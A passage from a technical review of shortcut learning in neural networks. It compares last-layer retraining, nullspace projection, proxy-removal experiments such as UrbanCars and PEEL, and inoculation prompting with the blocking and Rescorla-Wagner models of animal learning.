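Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a network in the ordinary way on data that contained a proxy. They then froze all but the last layer, which they replaced with a new one fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which the proxy no longer predicted the label. For the bird photographs, this set contained equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

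| Task and proxy | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences, negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxicity of a comment, mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

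Average accuracy fell because the proxies were useful on most examples. The gains for the worst groups must have come from features that the frozen layers already computed.

They also tested a network without retraining it. It had been trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. When the two conflicted, it got only 38.4% of the worst group right, but when they placed the birds on plain grey, it got 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. So the first network's last layer already gave the birds enough weight to decide the answer. The background had outweighed them, and removing it unmasked them.

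These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many kinds of bird, so they may have recognised birds before they saw the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a handwritten zero or one above a harder image. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A probe could still decode the lower image well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training pictures, a probe could decode cars and trucks almost as well as it could from a network that could not rely on the digit during training.

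Hermann and Lampinen's results are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduce theirs as contrary. A losing cue can disappear when the winning cue is much easier to learn and leaves no errors. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions to the winning cue, and many networks start from pretrained weights, so complete disappearance should be less common outside the laboratory. Strong and frequent shortcuts develop before intended features, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves for very wide networks. Removing a shortcut early may therefore leave the network with fewer learned features to use instead.

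Replacing the last layer does little by itself. Earlier work had found that it helped even when the new layer was trained on data as unbalanced as the original, but in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced most of this benefit to a better balance of groups in the retraining data. When they kept the original balance, accuracy on the worst-performing group did not improve. A new last layer apparently uses the old proxy again if that proxy still predicts the label. The same reasoning applies to any proxy that the trainers forgot to balance. If signatures were still correlated with waterbirds in the retraining set, the new layer could use them as readily as anatomy.

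### How much lies deeper

Last-layer retraining also has limits when the data are balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet network that classified pictures by shape rather than texture only 21.4% of the time when the two conflicted. Retraining the last layer on photographs with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them had raised it to 81.4%. The frozen layers contained some usable information about shape, but far less than a network can learn.

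To measure how much of a shortcut's damage a new last layer can undo, Tsoy trained a network on data with a shortcut and, in parallel, trained a replacement for some of its layers on clean data. Replacing only the last layer in ImageNet-pretrained networks removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors caused by a very common shortcut. Also replacing the block of layers just before it removed most of the rest. So most of what these networks needed to use the intended feature had survived training on the shortcut.

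Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, identified one reason why retraining only the last layer doesn't fully remove a network's reliance on a proxy. Half of each picture showed a digit, which was the proxy, and the other half showed a photograph, which was the intended feature. To measure reliance, they swapped each half in turn and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in the original network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. The limit came from a standard step that averages each feature over the whole picture before the last layer. If a unit responds to both halves, its average mixes them, so the last layer has to keep or discard both together.

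Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which parts of the picture to weight, and trained it together with the last layer. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% of a network for which the digit had never been predictive. The frozen layers had already represented the photograph well, but in a form that the old last layer could not separate from the digit. A probe attached only to the last hidden layer would have underestimated how quickly the network could come to rely on the photograph.

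### Removing a cue direction by direction

Trainers can also try to remove a cue from the representation itself. A network's activations for one input are a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier finds a direction in that space along which the cue varies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats three steps:

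1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property.
2. Subtract from every point its component along the direction the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until none does better than guessing.

They applied it to word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, to remove information about gender. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%, so the method had found traces of gender that nobody had listed.

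Each round removes the direction the classifier was using and trains a new classifier, as an experiment on the next proxy would, but the new classifier may be using what remains of the same cue. Thirty-five rounds are therefore not evidence of 35 separate cues. Suppose a single direction separates the average male-biased word from the average female-biased one, and the trained classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Subtracting the classifier's direction leaves 60% of the distance between the averages, which the next classifier then uses. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the line between the averages blocks linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did.

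The procedure also doesn't remove everything, since a small nonlinear network could still recover gender from the projected words with 85.0% accuracy. A last layer that takes a weighted sum can't use this remaining information, but it could if training changed the layers beneath it, and additional hidden layers could use it too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in reward models. Projecting out a direction reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, but worked poorly for sycophancy and for preferences between different models' writing styles.

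### Extractability in pretrained language models

Whether a cue can be decoded from a model's representations is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the model will use it. Probes can recover who did what to whom from the representations of BERT, a pretrained language model, with over 90% accuracy. Yet when researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, it accepted almost any pair that shared the same words. For example, it inferred that the judge followed the lawyer from a sentence in which the lawyer followed the judge.

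Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that which cue a model uses depends on how easily it can extract one compared with another. They measured this in bits, as a description length like the one Marty and colleagues used, which is short if the model quickly learns to detect the cue. They let all the model's weights change during this measurement, so it reflects how quickly fine-tuning could find the cue, as well as whether the cue can be detected in a frozen layer.

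In one study, researchers fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of an intended feature and a proxy such as sentence length or tense. At first, every training sentence had both or neither. The researchers then added counterexamples, which had the proxy but not the intended feature, and recorded the smallest share that brought the model to near-perfect performance. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the proxy, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation ranging from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the intended feature was the easier one, models often used it without any counterexamples.

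In a synthetic version with a small network trained from scratch, the network adopted the intended feature when the two cues were equally extractable and counterexamples made up just 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was far harder to extract, such as whether the first number in a sequence equals the last, the network failed to adopt it even when counterexamples were common. The network was able to learn that feature, but the other cue kept it from doing so. Lovering and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature unless pretraining has already made it extractable enough.

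This suggests that ranking the remaining cues by their extractability in the pretrained model could predict the next proxy. Lovering and colleagues did not test such a ranking, because each of their tasks had only one proxy and one intended feature. They also note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to models that learn from rewards.

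The amount of pretraining changes which cues a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models preferred grammatical rules only after abundant pretraining. So when training removes one proxy, a heavily pretrained model might use the intended feature next, even if a lightly pretrained one would use another superficial cue.

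### Is pretraining the first phase of blocking?

Pretraining differs from the first phase of Kamin's blocking experiment, although it comes before fine-tuning and favours some cues over others. Kamin's rats had learned that the noise predicted the shock, whereas a network pretrained on general photographs has learned to detect lakes but not that they predict waterbirds.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse a simple network in which this difference is exact. Each input has its own hidden weight and output weight, and its influence on the prediction is their product. After pretraining, they keep the hidden weights but reset the output so that the network predicts zero for everything. Gradient descent changes both weights, so for a given error a cue's influence grows at a rate proportional to

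hidden weight² + output weight²

Suppose pretraining has left the lake with a hidden weight of 1 and the signature with 0.1, and both output weights start at zero. The lake's influence at first grows 100 times as fast as the signature's. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, pretraining has changed the cues' salience but left their associative strength, V, at zero. The prediction error is still at its full size when fine-tuning begins, so the lake overshadows the signature rather than blocking it.

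Pretraining does not always have this effect in the theory. Under some starting weights, fine-tuning settles on the solution with the smallest total of

(new weight)² ÷ size of the pretraining weight

Under some starting weights, two cues that always appear together and had pretraining weights of 3 and 1 divide the outcome into 0.75 and 0.25. Under others, pretraining makes no difference and each cue gets 0.5. In still other cases, the network favours solutions that use few cues, with or without a preference for cues from pretraining. Anguita and colleagues found that the weight scales identified by the theory also affect how well larger image networks fine-tune, but they did not test competing proxies against each other.

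The blocking analogy works better when the model keeps its output layer. A language model produces text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it may start fine-tuning with habits that already earn part of the reward. Those habits leave less error to drive the learning of alternatives, as the noise did for Kamin's rats. The same applies to a second round of fine-tuning if the model learned the task's proxy in the first.

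### Learned but unused, or not learned

According to the comparator hypothesis, a losing cue is learned but not expressed. This describes many pretrained networks better than the idea that the cue was never learned. That idea does fit the XOR feature in Hermann and Lampinen's networks, and perhaps the cars and trucks that lost to a perfectly predictive digit. Which explanation applies seems to depend mostly on how hard the cue is to extract, what the network learned in pretraining, and how many errors the winning cue leaves.

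Even when a network already represents the losing cue, it does not behave like Miller's rats. The rats had to experience the winning cue without the outcome, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' network classified birds correctly as soon as the background was made grey. But if the last layer gives no weight to a decodable losing cue, showing the network the old proxy without its label won't teach it to use that cue unless the cue is also present or shares hidden units with the proxy. The network has to learn the new weights from examples that connect the losing cue to the label.

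An experimenter can tell these cases apart before choosing a remedy. If the network uses a losing cue as soon as the experimenter neutralises the winning cue, the last layer already gives the losing cue weight. If the cue takes over only after last-layer retraining, the network had represented it without relying on it. If it takes over only when the whole network trains, the earlier layers had to learn it or at least make it easier to separate from other cues. Pretraining should move cues from the third group into the first two, which is one reason to compare pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, as Alavi does.

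The head start can favour the wrong cue. Suppose a network can no longer rely on the lake, and its hidden layers already represent the signature but not the webbed feet. It can then start using the signature after a small change to its last layer, but it must form new detectors before it can use the feet. If the signature is right often enough, using it may remove most of the error before those detectors form.

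## Removing shortcuts one at a time from image classifiers

Testing whether a network starts using the signature once the lake no longer helps requires pictures with at least two proxies. The standard bird photographs have only one, so Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, the car pictures introduced earlier. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, such as an alley for a sedan or a forest road for a truck. A nearby object, such as a stop sign for a city car or a horse for a country car, also matches in 95%. They chose the background and object independently, so both match the car in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%, which is 20 pictures out of 8,000.

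Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the pictures in which both proxies are wrong. Li and colleagues instead measured how far accuracy falls below its usual level when only the background is wrong, when only the object is wrong, and when both are. After standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as the training set. When one proxy was wrong, the model could usually still get the answer right by using the other, so its accuracy fell by 15.3 points for the background and 11.2 for the object, compared with 69.2 when both were wrong.

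### Correcting for one proxy

Li and colleagues then compared four methods that require the trainers to label the background or the object in each training picture. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the network is doing worst. Domain-independent training fits a separate output layer for each kind of background or object. Subsampling discards pictures until all groups are the same size, and the fourth method is last-layer retraining. With labels for both proxies, every method reduced all three drops. With labels for only one proxy, every method increased the drop for the other:

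| Labels used | Method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training, for comparison | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| | Domain-independent | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Standard training, for comparison | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
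| | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| | Domain-independent | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| | Last-layer retraining | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

The drop shrank in all eight cases when both proxies were wrong, so correcting for one proxy helped on the hardest pictures even though it hurt on others.

A larger drop for one proxy may only mean that the network makes less use of the other. A fairer measure is the accuracy lost when the object is wrong, averaged over right and wrong backgrounds, which can be calculated from the published accuracies. This loss is 33 points for the standard network. With background labels, it is 28 for domain-independent training, 32 for last-layer retraining, 38 for subsampling and about 40 for group DRO. So the domain-independent network depended on the object slightly less than the standard network did, even though its drop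 for a wrong object was more than twice as large.

When the labels were for the object, the average drop in accuracy from a wrong background rose from 37 points to between 38 and 44 for three of the methods, and to 64 for subsampling. Subsampling equalises the groups by keeping only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures, so the network has less chance to learn what the cars look like. Some of the increase in its dependence on the background may come from the lack of data rather than the removal of the other proxy.

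Other methods guess which pictures contradict a proxy instead of using labels. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Li and colleagues collected the mistakes after one pass, the final network's accuracy drop for a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points and its drop for a wrong object grew to 13.3. When they collected them after two passes, the result was reversed, with drops of 23.3 points for a wrong background and 5.3 for a wrong object. Which proxy the final network relied on more depended on which one the first network was using when they stopped training it.

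### Watermarks on cartons

Li and colleagues also found a proxy in ImageNet that nobody had put there deliberately. Many of the training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, probably because the pictures came from carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

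Li and colleagues then froze a network's earlier layers and retrained the last one on pictures altered to disrupt a single proxy. Changing the textures raised the benefit of a watermark for recognizing cartons from 30 to 36 points, and the loss from a misleading background from 5.19 to 5.66. Changing the backgrounds also raised the carton figure to 36, but slightly reduced the harm that watermarks did across all classes. These effects are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. The ImageNet test set used here has 50 pictures per class, so six points is three pictures of cartons. Li and colleagues also point out that restyling a picture can leave the watermark intact or make it stand out more. If it stood out more, the alteration itself strengthened the cue, and the network may not have been compensating for a lost proxy.

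Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and combines their predictions according to which alteration a new picture resembles. On UrbanCars it cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but trainers have to know all the proxies beforehand.

### When removing a proxy breaks a group

Alavi worked out exactly when correcting for one proxy should make a classifier do worse on a group of pictures. The theory covers linear classifiers like the one in the unsigned waterbird example. It assumes that each cue matches the label with some probability ρ above one half, and that the cues make their mistakes independently. Trainers remove a proxy by randomizing its value in every training picture.

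With a logistic loss and unlimited data, each remaining cue comes to move the score up or down by its log-odds:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Alavi's "salience" is 2.94 for a cue that is right 95% of the time, 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time, and zero for a randomised cue. It describes how much the trained classifier uses a cue, not how quickly it learned the cue, so it is closer to associative strength. "Influence" is a less confusing name.

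When a picture's intended feature is intact, its score is the sum of the influences of the cues that agree with the label, minus the influences of the other cues, as with the unsigned waterbird. The classifier is right when the score is above zero. Randomising a proxy that agrees with the label removes that proxy's influence from the score, so a group of pictures goes from right to wrong exactly when its score was positive but no larger than that influence.

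In one of Alavi's simulations, the intended feature was right 80% of the time and three proxies were right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their influences were 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The scores for two groups of pictures were:

| Proxies randomised | Only the second proxy is wrong | All three proxies are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | −3.96 |
| First | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| First and second | 1.79 | 0.98 |

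Randomising the first proxy lowered accuracy for the group in the middle column, and randomising the second restored it. Worst-group accuracy, in the last column, rose at every step. In the model, worst-group accuracy can stay at zero for several steps before it rises, but it never falls. Every remaining proxy in that group disagrees with the label, so removing one can only help.

To make the intended feature outweigh the remaining proxies in as few steps as possible, trainers should always remove the most influential proxy.

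The same rule holds when the intended feature and the remaining proxies always match the label. Gradient descent then approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A cue's influence is then proportional to the square of its size, as its salience was in the one-layer network.

### Measuring influence by editing one cue

Trainers rarely know how reliable each cue is, but they can directly measure its influence on the network's score. They randomise one cue in a set of pictures and record how much the score changes. Half of the edits leave the cue as it was, and the other half reverse it, which moves the score by twice the cue's influence. The average size of the change therefore equals the influence.

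In Alavi's model, removing one proxy doesn't change the order of the others, so a ranking made beforehand predicts the next proxy without further training. In simulations, after the most influential proxy was removed and the model retrained, the new measurements followed the original order in 98% of cases with three proxies and 94% with five. The exceptions involved proxies with nearly equal influence.

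Alavi turned this into a procedure called PEEL. It tries a list of edits and keeps those that change the score more than irrelevant edits such as cropping do. It then checks a sample to make sure the edits haven't changed the object itself, and retrains the network on edited pictures. It repeats these steps until no further edit changes the score more than the irrelevant ones do.

The predictions depend on removing each proxy completely. When Alavi edited only half of the training pictures, a proxy that was right 90% of the time kept an influence of about 0.85, and 35% of the groups that should have broken did, compared with 98% when Alavi edited every picture.

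### Cats and dogs with four proxies

To test the theory on deep networks, Alavi added four proxies to small photographs of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset: a black or white patch in the corner, a coloured border, a faint striped grating and a slight tint. Each proxy matched the animal 95% of the time. For each of the 16 possible combinations of removed proxies, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with five random starts.

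With no proxy removed, the networks scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on the worst group. They weren't using the animal at all. The table shows how far the score moved, on average, when a proxy was reversed completely, which should be twice its influence:

| Proxies removed | Patch | Border | Grating | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.52 | 7.37 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Patch | removed | 5.65 | 3.66 | 2.56 |
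| Patch and border | removed | removed | 6.12 | 2.95 |
| Patch, border and grating | removed | removed | removed | 3.14 |
| Grating and tint | 6.00 | 5.95 | removed | removed |
| Grating, tint and border | 6.00 | removed | removed | removed |
| Grating, tint and patch | removed | 5.82 | removed | removed |

After losing the patch, the networks relied most on the border, as the original ranking predicted. The grating came next, which the ranking did not predict because the grating and the tint were tied.

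In one of the five random starts, the network barely used the grating at first, with a value of 0.16, and used the tint much more. But when Alavi removed the proxies one at a time, the grating overtook the tint, so a forecast based only on the first network would have wrongly put the grating last.

When a proxy was removed, the networks seldom used the intended features next. Average worst-group accuracy was 0% with no proxies removed, 0.1% with one removed, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three. It rose to 70.9% when all four were removed, close to the 73% that the networks then scored on ordinary pictures. The animal was a weaker cue than any single proxy, so according to the theory, every proxy had to be removed before the networks would rely on the animal.

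The theory predicts the direction of change for each group when trainers remove one more proxy. Of 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. Where the removed proxy had pointed to the right answer and another proxy pointed to a wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly in two of the 32 steps, but it was already almost zero in both and fell by less than one point. The worst group's average score improved in all 32 steps.

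In groups where trainers had already removed every proxy that was wrong, removing another lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 when the removed proxy was the last. The simple version of the rule predicted no change because it assumes that the network can always recognise the animal and so answer correctly without proxies. But the network mistakes some cats for dogs, and on those pictures the proxies had been supplying the right answer.

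### Eight proxies, and a test that misses them

Alavi then added four more proxies in the border area and removed only the original four. Accuracy on pictures in which only new proxies were wrong fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 possible combinations of wrong new proxies, 11 became significantly harder and none became easier. In the other four, only one proxy was wrong, and the three correct ones outweighed it. Training the network to ignore four proxies had not made it better at ignoring others.

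This experiment also showed that a natural test of reliance, editing one proxy and counting how many answers change, can miss proxies. With eight proxies, reversing one almost never changed an answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of the five runs, a version of PEEL that used this test found no proxies and stopped. The version that measured changes in the score found all eight in every run, and its final networks reached 71.2% accuracy on the worst group.

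An experimenter who counts changed answers could therefore conclude that a classifier has newly learned a proxy when it had learned that proxy earlier. The first test would show no reliance on the proxy because others outweighed it, and a later test, with fewer proxies left, would show heavy reliance.

### Birds with a watermark

Alavi's other main test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a photo agency's watermark. The background matched the bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

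| Proxies removed | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

This is the same pattern as on UrbanCars, but milder. Removing the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on pictures with the wrong watermark, and removing the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on pictures with the wrong background. The next proxy did much less harm here than with the cats and dogs because the bird was a stronger cue than either proxy.

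The rule correctly predicted the direction of these changes but didn't explain their size. Based on the average influences, the bird should have outweighed both proxies together, by about 4.7 to 3.5, so the classifier should not have failed on any group. The errors came from individual pictures in which the bird was harder to recognise than average. We can therefore use average influences to rank the proxies, but not to predict how many mistakes the next one will cause.

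Faulty edits can also make the network rely more on the next proxy. If a program meant to replace backgrounds sometimes replaces the bird too, while the label stays the same, the network learns that birds are unreliable. Alavi removed the background as a proxy and added this error to 5% of the edits. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. On pictures where the bird and its surroundings pointed to different answers, the share of answers that followed the bird fell from 90% to 18%. With both proxies removed, the same error rate lowered worst-group accuracy only to 96.8%, since the network had no strong proxy to use instead.

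Before the experiment, Alavi used the theory to predict that the network would tolerate more faulty edits than it did, up to 10% with the background removed and 50% with both proxies removed. The calculation assumed equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Correcting for this gave limits of 3% and 21%, which fit the results, though Alavi made the correction after seeing them.

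In all these tests, the experimenter had planted the proxies. To find unknown ones, Alavi had a language model compare captions of pictures that were hard for the network with captions of easy ones and suggest what differed. In one run on the bird pictures, the procedure confirmed the watermark as a proxy only after it had removed the background. This supports repeating the search after each removal, even if the network was already using the watermark before the background was removed.

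Trainers may find a proxy and still be unable to remove it. When an image generator made the edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the checks changed the true background, depending on the dataset and the kind of edit. On photographs of faces, where gender was a proxy for hair colour, the procedure did no better than standard training.

### Why the two theories disagree about growth

The Rescorla-Wagner rule and Alavi's logistic model can predict the same next proxy but differ on whether reliance on it grows. Consider a simple case with two proxies like those in UrbanCars, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The label and both cues take values of +1 or −1, and the car itself is left out.

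Under squared error, the average product of a cue and the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the average product of the two cues is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The two weights are equal by symmetry, and the error is smallest when

weight + 0.81 × weight = 0.90

so each weight is 0.50. With one cue removed, the middle term disappears and the other weight rises to 0.90. (The Rescorla-Wagner rule, with cues coded as present or absent, gives the same weights if a constant background cue is also present and all the learning rates for outcomes are equal.)

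Under logistic loss, each weight is 2.94 whether both cues are present or only one is. By the definitions used here, squared error predicts growth and logistic loss predicts pure unmasking.

The difference comes from how each model turns a sum of weights into a prediction. When both cues agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. Under squared error, two weights of 0.90 would predict 1.80, but the highest possible outcome is 1, so each weight has to shrink when the other cue is present. The logistic model converts the sum of its weights, 5.89, into a probability of 99.7%. This conversion keeps the prediction below 1, so neither weight has to shrink.

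This depends on the two cues making independent mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time, but half of those mistakes are on the same pictures. Each cue then has a logistic weight of 1.81, and removing one raises the other's weight to 2.94. If the cues always make the same mistakes and start with equal weights, removing one raises the other's weight from 1.47 to 2.94. Real proxies often occur together, as lakes and reeds do, so even a classifier trained with logistic loss should show some growth. Tests like UrbanCars, whose designers made the proxies independent, will tend to understate this growth.

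### What the networks did

The cats and dogs experiment provides a direct test. When only the patch and the border were left, reversing the patch moved the score by 6.00 and reversing the border moved it by 5.95. Removing one cue did not increase the effect of the other, which was 6.00 for the patch alone and 5.82 for the border alone. The logistic model predicts twice 2.94, or 5.89, in all four cases, while the squared-error calculation predicts that the remaining cue's weight will grow by 81%.

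The result shows that a theory of linear classifiers can describe what a deep network does with two simple, independent proxies. It doesn't show that squared error would have failed to produce growth, because these networks trained with logistic loss. The close match may also be partly luck. Alavi warns that the scale of a network's scores varies between runs, so only the order of the cues is safe to compare. In the experiment with eight proxies, the four that remained had values of 15 to 17, far above 5.89.

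The grating behaved differently. Its value rose from 3.56 to about 6 when the patch and the border were gone, and was 6.05 when the grating was the only proxy left. This looks like gradient starvation of a faint cue that the classifier was slow to learn. The tint was also faint, but its value didn't rise in the same way.

In pretrained networks, the remaining proxy's value also grew somewhat. In the bird experiment, removing the background raised the watermark's value from 2.6 to 3.3, and removing the watermark raised the background's from 4.4 to 5.0. But in the first of the five runs, removing the background increased the bird's effect on the score proportionally more than the watermark's. Swapping the bird changed the score by 9.4 before the background was removed and 12.5 afterwards, while randomising the watermark changed it by 1.54 before and 1.68 afterwards.

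The remaining shortcut's value grew more when Alavi fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions. Removing the background raised the watermark's value from 2.6 to 4.0, and removing the watermark raised the background's from 2.6 to 4.1. When Alavi froze CLIP and trained only a new last layer, the watermark's value fell from 5.6 to 4.9 and the background's rose from 5.5 to 5.6. The frozen version is essentially the theory's linear classifier. Its lack of clear growth suggests that the growth in the fine-tuned version came from changes in the features, which the theory leaves out, although a change in the scale of the scores could also explain part of it.

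A separate experiment gives weaker evidence of competition. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ImageNet pictures with backgrounds, watermarks or both. On test pictures with misleading cues, networks trained with backgrounds were the least accurate, those trained with watermarks were the most accurate, and those trained with both were in between. They infer that removing a weak proxy may make a network rely more on a strong one. However, they compared the networks' accuracies and didn't measure how reliance on one proxy changed when the other was removed.

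These results fit unmasking better than the large growth that squared error predicts. A proxy can still grow if stronger proxies had kept it from reaching its full weight, or if training can change the features beneath the last layer.

### Networks without a past

Nearly all these comparisons are between networks trained separately, as in Scimeca and colleagues' test of removing colour. PEEL resets the network to its initial weights each time it removes a proxy, and all but one of the methods Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars train the whole network. So these experiments can't show whether relying on one proxy for a long time makes the next easier or harder to learn.

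Last-layer retraining is a partial exception, because it keeps the features of a network that has already learned the proxies. Alavi tried it with every proxy removed from the retraining pictures. For the birds, worst-group accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.2% when the whole network was retrained from its ImageNet weights. For the cats and dogs, it averaged 19.0% and varied widely between runs, compared with 71.3% for networks trained from scratch.

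Pretraining had given the bird network useful features, whereas the features of the cat-and-dog networks contained little information about the animals. The pictures, the proxies and the size of the network also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Alavi had let the earlier layers of the cat-and-dog networks keep learning.

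A better test would be to take a network that already relies on the background, randomise the backgrounds, and continue training all its layers. The experimenter would measure the influence of the watermark and the bird after every pass, and compare the results with those from a new network trained on the same pictures. If the old network took longer to pick up the watermark, that would support learned inattention.

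## Supplying, ablating or penalising a solution during fine-tuning

A language model starts fine-tuning with abilities from earlier training, such as speaking Spanish or acting maliciously when prompted. During fine-tuning, trainers can request the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, remove the internal features that produce it, or penalise those features, and then see what the model learns instead.

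### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, trainers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for a trait they don't want, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish once the instruction was removed, but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model almost never wrote in capitals but still often spoke Spanish.

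They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted the answers that showed only one of the two traits. At test time the prompt asked for concise answers:

| Trait requested during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first row is low because that model had learned both traits together. The result also depends on the test prompt, since the 75% fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

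In Rescorla-Wagner terms, the instruction is cue A, and everything else that the training examples share with ordinary requests is cue B. Spanish and capitals are separate outcomes, each with its own prediction error. The model already speaks Spanish when told to, so A predicts Spanish from the start and B gains little strength for it. This is blocking, with the model's earlier training in place of Kamin's first phase. A doesn't predict capitals, so B can still gain strength for that outcome.

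The rule also predicts that, as a side effect, A will gain some of the strength that B would otherwise gain, because A is present while the model learns to capitalise. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish did weaken its capitalisation, for reasons that Tan and colleagues call unclear. They saw no such weakening in Qwen.

In another experiment they created the first phase themselves. They trained Qwen to answer in German when the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) was "You are Alice", and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers only. When the prompt in this second phase was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when it was "You are Alice", the model kept answering in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first phase, the model answered in German as Bob even if it had been trained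 with the Alice prompt.

So the name blocked German only after the model had learned to associate the two. The control isn't perfectly matched, because a model that skipped the first phase had also never learned to speak Spanish as Bob. The result was less clear in a version with Spanish and capitals, where Bob's name worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but Alice's name worked less well than a direct request for capitals.

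*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in probabilities. Leaving out scaling factors, the amount that training still has to teach about an answer is

log(probability under the training signal ÷ probability under the training prompt)

Suppose training pushes an answer's probability towards 0.5, and the untrained model gives it 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.1 under the inoculation prompt. Ordinary training, under the neutral prompt, has to raise the natural log of the probability by 6.2. The inoculation prompt raises it by 4.6 before training starts, leaving 1.6 for training. The gap left for training is the prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule on a logarithmic scale.

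### Do stronger requests block more?

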